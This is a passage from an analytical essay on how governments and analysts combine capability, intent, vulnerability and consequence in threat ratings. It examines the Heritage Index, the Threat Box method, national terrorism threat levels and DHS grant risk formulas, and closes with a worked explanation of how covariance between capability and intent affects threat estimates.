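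Neither the 2026 summary nor the introduction to the ratings gives a rule for combining behaviour and capability. The 2024 chapter mentions a "combination" that informs each country's final score. It adds that very limited abilities would lessen American concern even about a provocative state, so on that description weakness reduces a threat without eliminating it.

The scales have no zero either, since their lowest ratings are benign and marginal. Friendly intent instead rules out a threat earlier, when Heritage chooses whom to rate. According to the 2024 chapter, Heritage includes an actor solely because of its ability to present a meaningful challenge to a critical American interest. Taken literally, this would include nuclear-armed Britain. Heritage does not rate Britain, so it must already have excluded it for its friendly intent.

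Heritage also rates all the threats together. In 2026 it rated overall behaviour "aggressive", overall capability "gathering", and the overall threat "high". The four behaviour ranks average 4, or "aggressive". The capability ranks average 3.5, halfway between "capable" and "gathering", so Heritage might have averaged the ranks and rounded up. Under that method, the average capability would rise to 4 if Iran became so weak that Heritage dropped it from the list, even though the United States would have one fewer adversary.

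Heritage is a conservative institute, and it uses the index to argue for a military that can fight two major wars at once, with 400 warships and 1,200 Air Force fighters and ground-attack aircraft. The 2026 edition criticises President Biden's security strategy and quotes President Trump's at length. Heritage also ran Project 2025, a policy programme for a conservative administration, which many appointees from Trump's first term organised, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*. That doesn't make the ratings wrong. Heritage lowered Iran's capability by two steps in 2026, which does not strengthen the case for a larger military, although it reflects well on air strikes that Trump ordered. But Heritage publishes no rule for assigning ratings, so readers cannot check whether it chose a "high" rating to suit its politics.

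### Scoring cyber attackers

Companies face a similar problem with hackers. Piazza wrote *Quantifying Threat Actor Assessments* to help executives answer questions such as whether China is more dangerous to their organisation than Iran. The paper's method, Threat Box, scores the threat each group of attackers poses to a particular organisation, with separate scores for espionage, destructive attacks, disruptive attacks and crime for profit.

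The analyst scores intent from 1 to 5 according to why the group would choose this target. A group that attacks whoever is easiest scores 1. A group scores 2 if it is interested in the target's region, 3 if it is interested in the target's business sector, and 4 if it is interested in an ideology associated with the target. A group that wants something only this organisation's network holds scores 5. The analyst then subtracts up to 2 points for restraints on the attacker, with no deduction for strained relations with the United States and the full 2 points for strong diplomatic, economic and security ties.

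Capability also runs from 1 to 5. A group gets 1 if there is no evidence that it can carry out this type of attack, and 5 if several trusted sources confirm that it has already done so. The analyst deducts 2 points if the group uses tools that anyone can get, and nothing if it builds custom tools for each campaign.

Each final score can therefore range from −1 to 5. Piazza plots the two scores on a chart and states no formula for combining them. A friendly country's spies with a regional interest in the company would score 2 − 2 = 0 for intent, but the chart would still show their capability. Multiplying the scores would give zero however capable the spies were, and would turn two negative scores into a positive product.

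Subtracting a fixed number of points is questionable too. Close ties with the United States reduce an intent score of 5 to 3, a 40 per cent fall, but they reduce a score of 2 to zero. If good relations make any attack half as likely, for example, the analyst should halve the probability of an attempt instead of subtracting the same amount from every score.

The names of the scales are also misleading. The intent scale measures how specific an attacker's interest in the company is, so a criminal gang that breaks into any badly protected company gets the lowest score, even though it may be the most likely to attack. The capability scale mostly measures how good the evidence is, and a group with no record scores as "not capable".

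Even a detailed scale leaves room for error. In an example about an imaginary Texan oil company with operations in Saudi Arabia, Piazza uses a report on Iranian hackers to rate intent at 4 or higher, citing "region association", but Piazza's own scale gives a regional association only 2. If the scale's own author can make this mistake, several analysts working separately probably would too.

### What a terrorism threat level means

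Many governments publish a single national terrorism threat level. In Britain, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) sets it independently of ministers. JTAC is based at MI5's headquarters and brings together representatives of 16 departments and agencies, as Q Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work* explains.

Until 2006 the British government kept both the level and the method secret. The UK Government's *Threat Levels* (2006) then set out four criteria:

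- available intelligence, which is often fragmentary
- terrorist capability, including likely methods and the potential scale of an attack
- terrorist intentions, including overall aims and the sort of targets that would suit them
- timescale, meaning how close an attack might be.

ProtectUK's *Current terrorism threat level*, a page on a police advice site, lists the same four factors. Intelligence differs from the other three because it is the evidence analysts use to judge them, so multiplying it by them would make no sense. Neither account mentions scores or arithmetic.

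The resulting level indicates how likely an attack is. At LOW, an attack is highly unlikely. At MODERATE it is possible but not likely, at SUBSTANTIAL likely, and at SEVERE highly likely. CRITICAL means an attack is highly likely in the near future, so the top two levels differ more in timing than in probability. The potential scale of an attack is among the criteria, but the level does not show it. This matters because frequent attacks are not always deadly. ICCT's *Terrorist Threat Assessment 2019 2021* (2022), a comparison of several countries by a research centre in The Hague, found that left-wing extremists carried out roughly half of the attacks but caused only a fraction of the casualties.

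The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) sets Australia's terrorism threat level. The Australian Government's *Current National Terrorism Threat Level* defines PROBABLE, the middle of five levels, as "a greater than fifty per cent chance of an onshore attack or attack planning" within twelve months. Because attack planning counts, the forecast can be correct even if no attack occurs.

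Canada's threat level comes from ITAC, an assessment centre housed at the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. When the government raised the level from low to medium in October 2014, its spokesman said medium meant that an individual or group had the intent and the capability to commit an act of terrorism. This is a plain statement of the two-factor checklist. ITAC's published definition is vaguer, under which medium means that a violent act of terrorism could occur. The level was still medium in 2025.

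In the Netherlands, the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security sets the national threat level on a scale of 1 to 5 and explains each decision in a written assessment of who might attack and how. The coordinator raised the level from 3 to 4 in December 2023, meaning there was a real chance of an attack, and it was still 4 in 2025. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU member states and found their threat assessments broadly stable compared with the year before.

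The United States dropped its standing threat level in 2011. The colour code it had used since 2002 ran from green to red but never fell below yellow, the middle colour. The Department of Homeland Security replaced it with a system that issues an alert, with an expiry date, when officials have a credible threat to report. The department later added bulletins on general trends. An American alert therefore gives new information, whereas a British or Australian level describes a condition that can last for years.

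Threat levels are hard to compare across countries, partly because they cover different periods. In Britain, SEVERE now means that an attack is highly likely within six months. If that means an 80 per cent chance, and attacks occur at random at a steady rate, the chance over twelve months would be 96 per cent. Australia's PROBABLE starts at a 50 per cent chance over twelve months, which under the same assumption is about 29 per cent over six. Population also matters, because a larger country can have the same threat level with less danger to each resident.

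### What moved Australia's level

ASIO lowered the threat level from PROBABLE to POSSIBLE in 2022 and raised it back to PROBABLE on 5 August 2024. Its director-general explained both changes in unusual detail in *National Terrorism Threat Level* (Burgess, 2024). In 2022, after the collapse of the Islamic State group's self-declared caliphate, the agency was investigating fewer extremists "with the intent and capability to conduct an attack onshore".

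By 2024 more Australians were becoming radicalised, faster, and more were willing to use violence. In four months there had been eight attacks or disrupted plots involving alleged or possible terrorism. The alleged perpetrators were aged 14 to 21. Burgess said ASIO had no intelligence about a current plan, and that the decision was not a direct response to the war in Gaza, though the war had worsened tensions at home.

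Almost all of these reasons concern intent. Burgess expected an individual or small group to use a knife, a gun or an improvised explosive, and did not say that extremists had become more skilled. Capability still matters, because the skill an attacker needs depends on the method. Suppose 1,000 people would like to attack, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of trying this year, which makes five attempts on average. If they all try to build bombs that work 2 per cent of the time, the country can expect one successful attack every ten years. If they use knives and succeed 80 per cent of the time, it can expect four a year. The change of weapon makes success 40 times as likely, with no change in the attackers' skill or intent. The typical knife attack may kill fewer people, however.

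The example also needs the number of potential attackers, which capability times intent does not include. A national threat level depends on all of them, known and unknown. When ASIO referred to fewer extremists with intent and capability, it was counting people who met both conditions, not estimating how dangerous any one of them was.

On 14 December 2025, an attack on a Jewish event at Bondi Beach in Sydney killed 15 people. Australia's terrorism threat level was PROBABLE at the time, and still was when ASIO's director-general, Burgess, gave an annual threat assessment in June 2026. Xinhua's *Australia facing unprecedented number of terror threats* (2026) quotes him as saying that politically motivated violence was becoming "more likely than 'probable' suggests". But ASIO uses the next level, EXPECTED, only when it has intelligence about a specific attack, and it had none.

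The scale therefore measures probability up to PROBABLE and a kind of evidence above it. If ASIO thought an attack 95 per cent likely but did not know where or by whom, the level would be the same as at 51 per cent. This is a serious flaw when the most likely attacker is a lone person with a knife, who leaves little specific intelligence to find. Rintoul's *Tony Burke says country's terror threat level system under review* reported that Burke, the home affairs minister, told parliament that PROBABLE was a spectrum, and confirmed that the system was under review. In September, the New England Times' *Australia reflects on 9/11 as spy chief warns terrorism threat is rising* (2026) carried a further warning that international terrorism was again a significant concern.

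### Inferring both factors from the last attack

Vandepeer observed that agencies often infer an adversary's intent and capability from its most recent attack. An attack is good evidence of both, since the attackers wanted to carry it out and were able to. But the evidence comes too late to warn anyone about that attack, and it may not help much in predicting the next one if the method or the attackers are different.

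Several of these systems explicitly take past attacks into account. Under the British criteria, analysts judge capability from "previous attacks or from intelligence". Threat Box gives its top capability score only to groups that have already carried out the type of attack in question, and Heritage infers intent from states' recent actions.

Britain's threat level last changed on 30 April 2026, when JTAC raised it from SUBSTANTIAL to SEVERE. The day before, a man had stabbed two people in Golders Green, a part of London with a large Jewish community. The UK Government's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026) attributed the change partly to the stabbing, but also to the threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups, which had been rising for some time. Jarvis, as security minister, gave parliament the same explanation two weeks later in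 *National security developments and the national threat level*. Outsiders can't tell whether JTAC would have raised the level that week without the stabbing.

How much one attack should change an estimate depends on how much is already known. If a country has had 20 attacks in ten years, another raises the average from 2 a year to 2.1, which is no reason for alarm. If a group has never attacked anyone, its first attack can turn a vague suspicion about its intent into near certainty. Attacks can also inspire imitators, in which case a larger increase in the estimate is reasonable for a while.

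ASIO has been slower to react, so Vandepeer's observation fits some decisions better than others. ASIO did not raise the level immediately after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, because it saw no terrorist leaders inspiring attacks in Australia. The level did not change after Bondi either, but it had already been PROBABLE for more than a year, and the next level up required a specific plot.

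Foiled plots cause the opposite mistake. In May 2026 Jarvis counted 19 late-stage plots that MI5 and the police had disrupted in Britain since 2020. The plots showed intent, but an analyst who measured capability by completed attacks would score the plotters as incapable. Some may have been incompetent, while others would have succeeded if the police had come a day later. An analyst has to estimate what would have happened without intervention, which the record of attacks does not show.

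### Whether the levels predict attacks

No published study seems to have tested whether higher threat levels are followed by more attacks. A proper test would be difficult, but researchers have some of the material they would need. For example, *Terrorism Threat Assessment 2018*, by Van der Heide and Bergema, collects information on attacks and official threat assessments in 32 countries from January 2018 to August 2019.

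Britain's level has never been below SUBSTANTIAL since the government began publishing it in August 2006, and most of the time it has been SEVERE. Nobody can therefore test whether attacks are rarer at LOW. Even comparing SUBSTANTIAL with SEVERE would take decades. If attacks occur in 60 per cent of half-years at SUBSTANTIAL and 80 per cent at SEVERE, a researcher would need about 80 half-years at each level, or about 80 years of data in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

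A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if the response to it prevents the attack, as might happen when JTAC raises the level and the police put more officers outside synagogues. A one-step change may have little effect, however. In the 2006 system, SUBSTANTIAL and SEVERE shared the same "heightened" response, so moving from one to the other would not by itself have changed the general level of protection.

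Australia's definition is easier to test in principle because it gives a probability and a deadline, but it is also easy to satisfy. ASIO and the police disrupted 24 attacks between 2014 and August 2024, about 2.4 a year. If plots came at random at that rate, more than 90 per cent of years would contain at least one. The plots were not spread evenly, and ASIO's caseload was shrinking when it lowered the level in 2022. Still, a forecast that put the chance of "attack or attack planning" above 50 per cent would probably have been right in most years.

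After the Bondi attack, ASIO defended its warning in its *Senate Estimates opening statement February 2026* (2026), which said that Australians should be shocked by an attack but not surprised, because PROBABLE means that an attack or attack planning is more likely than not. That is a fair account of what the level meant, but one attack is weak evidence that the level was right. If one forecaster had given a 60 per cent chance of an attack that year and another had given 30 per cent, the attack would only double the odds that the first was right rather than the second. Judging either forecaster would require many forecasts and a record of how often events at each stated probability occurred.

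### Judgement against arithmetic

There is a good case for deciding these levels by judgement. A formula cannot score attackers whom nobody has discovered, and Burgess doubts that even a "vast army" of officers could reliably find a person who has radicalised alone online. Experienced analysts can allow for such people, for example by considering how many recent attackers were previously unknown. They can also notice when one fact affects both intent and capability, and avoid counting it twice.

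Judgement can also be careful. ASIO's analysts use structured techniques to challenge one another's assumptions. *UK National Threat Level* (Jarvis, 2026), a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, describes JTAC's conclusion as an independent and "agreed" assessment that takes account of all relevant intelligence. Multiplying two ratings from 1 to 5 would not improve on this, because the ranking of threats could depend on how the levels were numbered.

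The main objection is that outsiders cannot check the judgement, because the intelligence is secret and neither JTAC nor ASIO publishes how much weight it gave each consideration. An agreed assessment also hides disagreement. If half the analysts wanted SEVERE and the other half SUBSTANTIAL, the public would see the same word as if all of them had been sure. An agency could raise the level after an attack because the evidence had changed, or because leaving it alone would look complacent, and the announcement might read the same in both cases.

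Arithmetic only partly answers this objection, because anyone can confirm that 4 times 5 is 20, but not that an adversary's intent deserved a 4. Agencies could instead make their conclusions checkable while keeping their reasons secret, just as people can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather without understanding the forecasting model. They would have to state a probability and a period, define what counts as an attack, and keep a public record of the results. Australia comes closest to doing this. Britain has moved towards it by specifying a six-month period, although "highly likely" is still open to interpretation. Both governments were reviewing their systems in mid-2026. In Australia, Burgess has complained that the scale no longer conveys how likely an attack is. Britain's review is about its level covering only terrorism and not threats from foreign states.

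Britain's terrorism threat level was still SEVERE on 22 September 2026, according to a banner on Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026). Three weeks later, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said the most marked trend of the year was that anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievances were "tipping into terrorist intent", according to Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*.

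The table compares the systems. None of them comes with a published formula that multiplies capability by intent.

| System | Factors | Result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of U.S. Military Strength | Behaviour and capability | Two ratings per country, one overall | High (2026) |
| Threat Box | Intent and capability, each less a modifier | A position on a chart | Differs by target |
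| United Kingdom | Intelligence, capability, intentions, timescale | Likelihood of an attack | SEVERE (September 2026) |
| Australia | Intent and capability, in ASIO's explanations | Chance of an attack or attack planning in twelve months | PROBABLE (June 2026) |
| Canada | Intent and capability, in the 2014 explanation | Likelihood of a violent act | Medium (2025) |
| Netherlands | Who might attack and how, in prose | Chance of an attack | 4 out of 5 (2025) |
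| United States | Whether a threat is credible, specific and imminent | Temporary alerts and bulletins | No standing level |

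## Risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence

A single national threat level is no help in deciding which cities should get money for protection. The US government has had to make that decision every year since the attacks of September 2001. By mid-2008 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had handed out almost $20 billion in grants, and it had come to rank states and cities with a three-factor formula:

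risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Neither capability nor intent appears by name, because both are inside the threat term.

### The three factors

RAND defines the factors as quantities that analysts can legitimately multiply. Threat, as before, is the probability of a specific attack on a specific target in a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage, given that it takes place. Consequence is the expected amount of damage, given that the attack does some. Their product is the expected damage over the period:

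risk = P(attack) × P(damage given attack) × E(damage given a damaging attack)

where E stands for the expected value.

Suppose the chance that terrorists attack a stadium with a truck bomb is 0.02 a year, half of such attacks would kill someone, and those that did would kill 200 people on average. The risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × 200 = 2 expected deaths a year. In nearly every year nobody would die, since a deadly attack would happen about once a century.

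Each type of damage needs its own calculation. If the bomb would always break windows but kill people only half the time, the stadium's vulnerability is 1 for property damage and 0.5 for deaths.

Intelligence agencies usually describe threats by group, since they want to find and stop the people involved. RAND describes them by target and method, because someone dividing a budget mainly needs to know what is in danger. Capability and intent belong to groups, so an analyst has to add up the threats from each group to get the threat to a target. Suppose one group has a 10 per cent chance of deciding to bomb the stadium this year, and a 15 per cent chance of managing to launch the attack if it does. A second group has a 1 per cent chance of deciding to, and a 50 per cent chance of managing it if it does. The threat to the stadium is then about 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.02.

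Capability also affects the other two factors. A group that learns how to get a truck past the barriers raises the stadium's vulnerability, and one that builds a bigger bomb raises the consequence. RAND's narrow definitions let an analyst treat the bigger bomb as a separate kind of attack, with its own values for threat, vulnerability and consequence. An analyst who gives a whole city one vulnerability score, without specifying an attacker or a weapon, loses track of what the score includes.

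RAND gives two reasons for defining risk this way. Analysts can compare very different targets, such as airports and electrical substations, in the same unit. Each factor also matches a kind of defence: intelligence work and action against terrorist groups reduce threat, guards and stronger buildings reduce vulnerability, and emergency services reduce consequence. For the stadium, halving any one of the three would reduce expected deaths by one a year, so the best choice is whichever is cheapest to halve, provided the other two don't change.

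The formula doesn't settle how to compare deaths with money. RAND gives the example of a crowded business district and an industrial park with oil refineries. Attacks on either would cause similar economic losses, but an attack on the business district would kill more people. Someone who counts only deaths will want to spend most of the protection money on the business district, while someone who cares mainly about the economy will want to divide it more evenly. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. A 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people comes to only two expected deaths a year.

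### Dividing the money

In *Homeland Security* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traces how DHS arrived at this formula. For fiscal years 2001 to 2003, officials largely equated risk with population. For 2004 and 2005, they added together threat, critical infrastructure and population density. They began multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence in 2006.

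In 2004 the programme for large cities gave $675 million to 50 urban areas. The government did not publish the exact formula, but according to RAND it reportedly gave population a weight of nine, infrastructure six and threat three. If the formula was a weighted sum, terrorists' capability and intent could account for at most a sixth of the maximum score. A city that no terrorist had considered attacking could still get up to 83 per cent of the maximum.

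RAND knew of no systematic way to choose or combine such indicators. It found that population alone was hardly better than random guessing for estimating how risk was shared among cities, but population weighted by density did much better in its simulations. RAND's explanation is that attacks on cities with large populations tend to have larger consequences, and densely populated cities tend to have a higher chance of being attacked.

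In the more ambitious 2006 model, experts used ten criteria to rate how vulnerable each type of asset was to each of several attack scenarios. DHS assessed the risk to individual assets and to whole areas, and GAO reports that DHS gave area risk twice the weight.

For 2007 and 2008, DHS stopped measuring vulnerability and gave every state and city a value of 1.0. Its officials reasoned that terrorists could reach almost any part of the United States because people can move freely around it. Read as a probability, a vulnerability of 1.0 means that every attack succeeds. The threat index now accounted for 20 per cent of the score and consequence for the other 80 per cent: 40 for population, 20 for economic output, 15 for important infrastructure and 5 for national security sites such as military bases.

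A factor that is the same for everyone does not affect the ranking, as with the intent that Pilch assumed. In this example, threat is measured in attacks per year and consequence in deaths.

| | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Risk | Risk with vulnerability set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 0.02 | 0.2 | 300 | 1.2 | 6 |
| City B | 0.01 | 0.8 | 200 | 1.6 | 2 |

City B has the higher risk because attacks there are four times as likely to succeed. If both cities get the same vulnerability value, whether 1 or any other constant, City A has the higher risk. A government that divides money in proportion to risk would then give City A 75 per cent of it, instead of the 43 per cent it should get.

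GAO's main criticism in 2008 was that, in practice, threat and consequence alone determined the scores, so DHS was ignoring real differences in vulnerability between places. GAO cited a study that had measured the vulnerability of US cities and found that it varied across the country. GAO recommended that DHS find a way to measure vulnerability, and the parts of the department that replied agreed.

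In 2008 the seven areas ranked highest for risk shared 55 per cent of the money for cities, about $61 million each on average, while the other 53 shared the rest, about $6.6 million each. A year later GAO noted that DHS had not acted on the recommendation. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that runs the grants, said the time between one year's allocations and the next had been too short. GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented, because from 2011 DHS calculated vulnerability separately, using data on infrastructure and borders.

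Vulnerability is hard to measure well. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), written by a committee of outside experts, describes an index that DHS used for clusters of important sites. Experts scored features such as fences, gates and parking, and DHS averaged the weighted scores. In a made-up example for downtown Chicago, better security raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, which DHS called a 31.06 per cent decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell whether this meant a decrease in expected losses, casualties or only a score. If each figure could be off by 20 per cent, the true values might be in the opposite order. Multiplying such an index by threat and consequence would not give expected deaths, and it could mislead people more than using an openly arbitrary value of 1.0 for vulnerability.

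### The weight of threat

FEMA also cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 for some of its grants. According to the National Research Council, FEMA wanted the priorities to depend less on assumptions about terrorists, because the next attack might be unlike any before it. Some of these grants also paid for preparation for other disasters.

In a true product, this cut would not have changed the ranking or the shares, because the weight multiplies every score by the same constant. Weights matter when the factors are added or when each is raised to a power. In the table below, City C scores 90 out of 100 for threat and 40 for consequence, and City D scores 30 for threat and 50 for consequence.

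| Rule | City C | City D | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat × consequence | 3,600 | 1,500 | C |
| (0.2 × threat) × (0.8 × consequence) | 576 | 240 | C |
| (0.1 × threat) × (0.9 × consequence) | 324 | 135 | C |
| 0.2 × threat + 0.8 × consequence | 50 | 46 | C |
| 0.1 × threat + 0.9 × consequence | 45 | 48 | D |

City C has 2.4 times City D's risk in each of the first three rows. The new weights affect only the sum, where the cut puts City D ahead.

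DHS described its model as a product but said that threat accounted for 20 per cent of the total score. Another chapter of *The Path Forward*, the National Academies' 2010 review, notes that this weight makes no sense unless DHS was using a different formula. The committee found that DHS multiplied the terms in some analyses and added them in others, so the results could not be compared.

With threat at 10 or 20 per cent and vulnerability constant, population largely determined the rest of the score. The committee concluded that, to a first approximation, FEMA was using population as a stand-in for risk, and recommended that FEMA say openly that population density was the main basis for the grants. FEMA staff said that the recipients found this approximation fairly acceptable. Capability and intent, the only two terms in Singer's equation, now had only a minor effect on a score based mainly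 on population. The threat component covered only foreign terrorists and people they inspired, so a serious problem with domestic extremists would not raise a city's score.

The committee did not accept a lower weight as a way of dealing with uncertainty, and wanted DHS to state plainly how uncertain its threat estimates were. FEMA's position is easier to defend as policy than as measurement. Emergency equipment lasts for years, while intelligence about who is plotting against which city goes out of date much sooner. But a score that mostly leaves out the chance of an attack is not an estimate of terrorism risk, and officials should not present it as one.

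GAO had judged the method more favorably in 2008, calling it reasonable overall. One of its reasons was that DHS would have had to change the weights substantially before any city entered or left the top seven. The top seven therefore didn't depend much on the exact weights, but that is little evidence that they were the right cities. New York has a large population, a large economy and a lot of infrastructure, so it will rank high under almost any weighting of the three. RAND had found that a ranking by population alone was nearly worthless, even though such a ranking would be perfectly stable because it has no weights to change.

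RAND also questioned whether risk should decide the grants. Ideally, money goes where it reduces risk the most. If New York faces more risk than Des Moines, Iowa, but a dollar prevents more harm in Des Moines, the dollar should go there. Nobody had the data to estimate how much risk a dollar would reduce in each place, so RAND considered dividing the money by risk the next best approach, reasoning that places with more risk probably have more opportunities to reduce it.

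### Floods and terrorists

The National Research Council found that breaking risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence was sound for every kind of hazard. It found that multiplying the three factors was adequate for natural hazards such as floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, but not for terrorism.

Engineers estimated flood risk on the Thames this way in the nineteenth century. For a flood, the threat is the probability that a river carries a given volume of water in a year. Vulnerability covers how high the river rises at that volume and whether the levee holds. Consequence is the damage to buildings on the flood plain. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, the water rose over some of the levees. Others collapsed at water levels they were supposed to withstand because the soil beneath them was weaker than engineers had expected. Both are failures of protection, so they count as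 vulnerability.

Flood engineers can estimate each factor from evidence. They often have 50 to 100 years of river measurements, can look for traces of older floods in the landscape, and can check their predictions against later floods. Their estimates may be off by a factor of three to ten or more, but they know roughly how large the error could be. Terrorism analysts have few attacks to learn from and depend heavily on expert opinion.

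The other difference is that a river does not react to the levee, and more data would not change that. Suppose a river has a 0.02 chance each year of reaching a dangerous level, the levee would fail half the time, and a failure would cost $200 million. The expected loss is $2 million a year. A stronger levee that fails one time in ten reduces it to $400,000, because the river is as likely to reach that level as before.

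By the same calculation, the new barriers cut expected deaths at the stadium from 2 a year to 0.4. But terrorists can see the barriers. If they choose an equally crowded shopping centre with no barriers instead, the city still has 2 expected deaths a year. The threat to the stadium has fallen and the threat to the shopping centre has risen, and the city's analysts will miss both changes if they keep using the old figures. Terrorists may also look for places where an attack would succeed easily and kill many people, so the three factors tend to be high together.

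This objection doesn't apply to RAND's equation if all three terms describe the same attack under the same defences, because the second and third terms are conditional on the attack. The committee accepted that analysts could in principle estimate probabilities of this kind and multiply them. It was more concerned about feedback, where a decision about one factor changes the others. A grant programme exists to change these factors, so its officials can't safely assume that changing one will leave the others the same.

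Flood risk involves some feedback. The committee notes that better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a levee fails. Development upstream and climate change also alter how often rivers flood. But houses take years to build and are easy to count, whereas a terrorist group can secretly change its target in an afternoon.

The National Academies chapter recommended that DHS replace risk = T × V × C with risk = f(T,V,C), where f means "some function of". The new notation is more accurate, but nobody can calculate risk with it until someone specifies the function. Until then, it is a checklist of three factors, much as threat = capability × intent is a checklist of two. The committee also asked for research on how to combine the factors in different circumstances.

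Such a checklist can still be useful. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs bridges, tunnels and airports, worked with DHS to assess a possible bomb attack on one of its sites. A computer simulation helped because it properly answered one of the three questions, showing that the damage could be worse than the authority's engineers had thought. The team then compared several combinations of reinforcement and security, and the authority's leaders chose one they could afford. The committee criticised the project's software for being too complicated and for giving scores to three or four significant figures.

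Estimates of consequence were also incomplete. The committee saw no DHS analysis that included social disruption, although frightening the public is often a main aim of terrorism. Counting only deaths and damaged buildings may lead to protecting the wrong places.

### The formula today

In *Homeland Security Grant Program* (2018), GAO was still asking FEMA to document its risk model more fully. DHS later commissioned an independent review from a research centre that RAND operates. In *Independent Review of the Homeland Security Grant Program Terrorism Risk Formula and Data*, Mitch, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2023) found that FEMA applied the formula competently and followed the law. But they thought that building the score from indices limited how well it could measure terrorism risk. Some of the data that the law requires, under wording from 2002, no longer had much to do with terrorism.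 They also doubted that the vulnerability component could cover all the targets that today's terrorists might choose. The reviewers, who included Henry Willis, the leader of RAND's 2005 study, suggested that FEMA consider other approaches, including dividing the money equally.

DHS still uses the three factors. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program*, which offers $1.064 billion, describes a method that uses threat, vulnerability and consequence to assess each area's relative risk. It defines risk as a function of the three, as the committee wanted, though DHS had already put similar wording in its official lexicon in 2008, before the committee reported.

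FEMA's current definition of vulnerability is close to RAND's. It covers whatever might make an attempted attack more likely to succeed, including infrastructure, borders, special events and the movement of people. Its measures of threat and consequence differ more from RAND's. FEMA assesses threat from reports that indicate possible harm in an area, and consequence from figures such as population and economic output. Counting or rating reports doesn't give the probability of an attack, nor does a city's population show how many people an attack would kill. The results can therefore rank places, but they don't estimate expected deaths.

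The ranking only partly determines who gets the money. By law, every state receives a minimum amount, and the Secretary of Homeland Security makes the final decisions after considering the risk assessments, expert advice, project feasibility and the administration's priorities.

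## When capability and intent depend on each other

When terrorists switch from a guarded stadium to an unguarded shopping centre, the threat to each site depends on its vulnerability, though officials had estimated the two separately. Capability and intent can also depend on each other. When they do, an analyst who estimates them separately and multiplies the results can be badly wrong about the threat, even if both estimates are right on average.

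### The covariance term

Let C be an adversary's capability and I its intent, with the analyst unsure of both. Then

E[CI] = E[C]E[I] + Cov(C, I)

where E stands for the average, weighted by probability. The left side is the average threat. The first term on the right is average capability times average intent, which is what the analyst gets by multiplying two separate estimates. The last term, the covariance, is the average of (C − E[C]) × (I − E[I]). It is positive if capability and intent tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent.

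Suppose that I is the chance that an adversary attempts an attack, C is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the adversary is equally likely to be either of two types.

| Capability and intent of the two types | Product of the averages | Covariance | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) or (0.1, 0.1) | 0.25 | +0.16 | 0.41 |
| (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) | 0.25 | −0.16 | 0.09 |

Capability and intent both average 0.5 in each row, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25 both times. But in the top row, the adversary is either high in both capability and intent, with a product of 0.81, or almost harmless, with a product of 0.01. In the bottom row, both possible adversaries have a product of 0.09.

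This is consistent with the rule that P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) is correct even when capability and intent are not independent. In the top row, 90 per cent of attempts come from the capable type, so an attempt succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. In the bottom row, 90 per cent of attempts come from the incapable type, so the success rate is 18 per cent. The analyst errs by using the average capability, 0.5, instead of the capability of those who attack.

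The error can be much larger when dangerous groups are rare. Suppose 990 of 1,000 groups score 0.01 on both factors and the other ten score 0.9 on both. Average capability and average intent are each about 0.019, and their product is about 0.0004. The true average threat is about 0.008, roughly 23 times that product, and nearly all of it comes from the ten groups.

An analyst can avoid the problem by multiplying capability by intent for each type, then averaging the products. The covariance is also zero if one factor is the same for every type. The identity holds for any two factors, including an AI system's capability and its propensity, but to use it an analyst must know how the factors are connected. They may be connected in the world, through the analyst's reasoning, or through the adversary's reaction to the defender.

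### Arms and aims

Hostile actors try to get weapons, as Aum Shinrikyo did. When intent leads to capability in this way, the covariance is positive.

Capability can also change intent. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how a state's aims can grow with its power, because a stronger state takes on more commitments and then needs more power to meet them. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new region Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

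More capability sometimes makes an actor less dangerous. A state that is hard to destroy can wait to see what others do, while a vulnerable one may attack at the slightest provocation. So around 1960 some American defence analysts argued that both superpowers would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. A government whose missiles can survive a first strike has less reason to launch them in a panic. Jervis adds that such a government might also use this protection as a shield for hostile actions elsewhere.

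A change in capability can also change intent, and the effect on intent can outweigh the change in capability. Suppose new weapons raise a state's capability from 0.5 to 0.6. If its intent stays at 0.2, the threat rises from 0.10 to 0.12. If the weapons make its leaders more ambitious and intent rises to 0.3, the threat rises to 0.18. If the weapons calm them and intent falls to 0.15, the threat falls to 0.09.

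Comparing different states doesn't show which of these will happen. The best-armed states may be mostly friendly, which makes the covariance between capability and hostile intent negative across states, even if each of them becomes more aggressive as it arms. An analyst watching one state needs to know how that state's aims change as it arms.

### Reading intent from weapons

Jervis uses the naval rivalry before the First World War to illustrate the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. Britain objected that a powerful German navy could only be an offensive weapon aimed at Britain. Edward Grey argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy was aimed at Britain, but says the British often overlooked how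 their own fleet threatened German trade and colonies.

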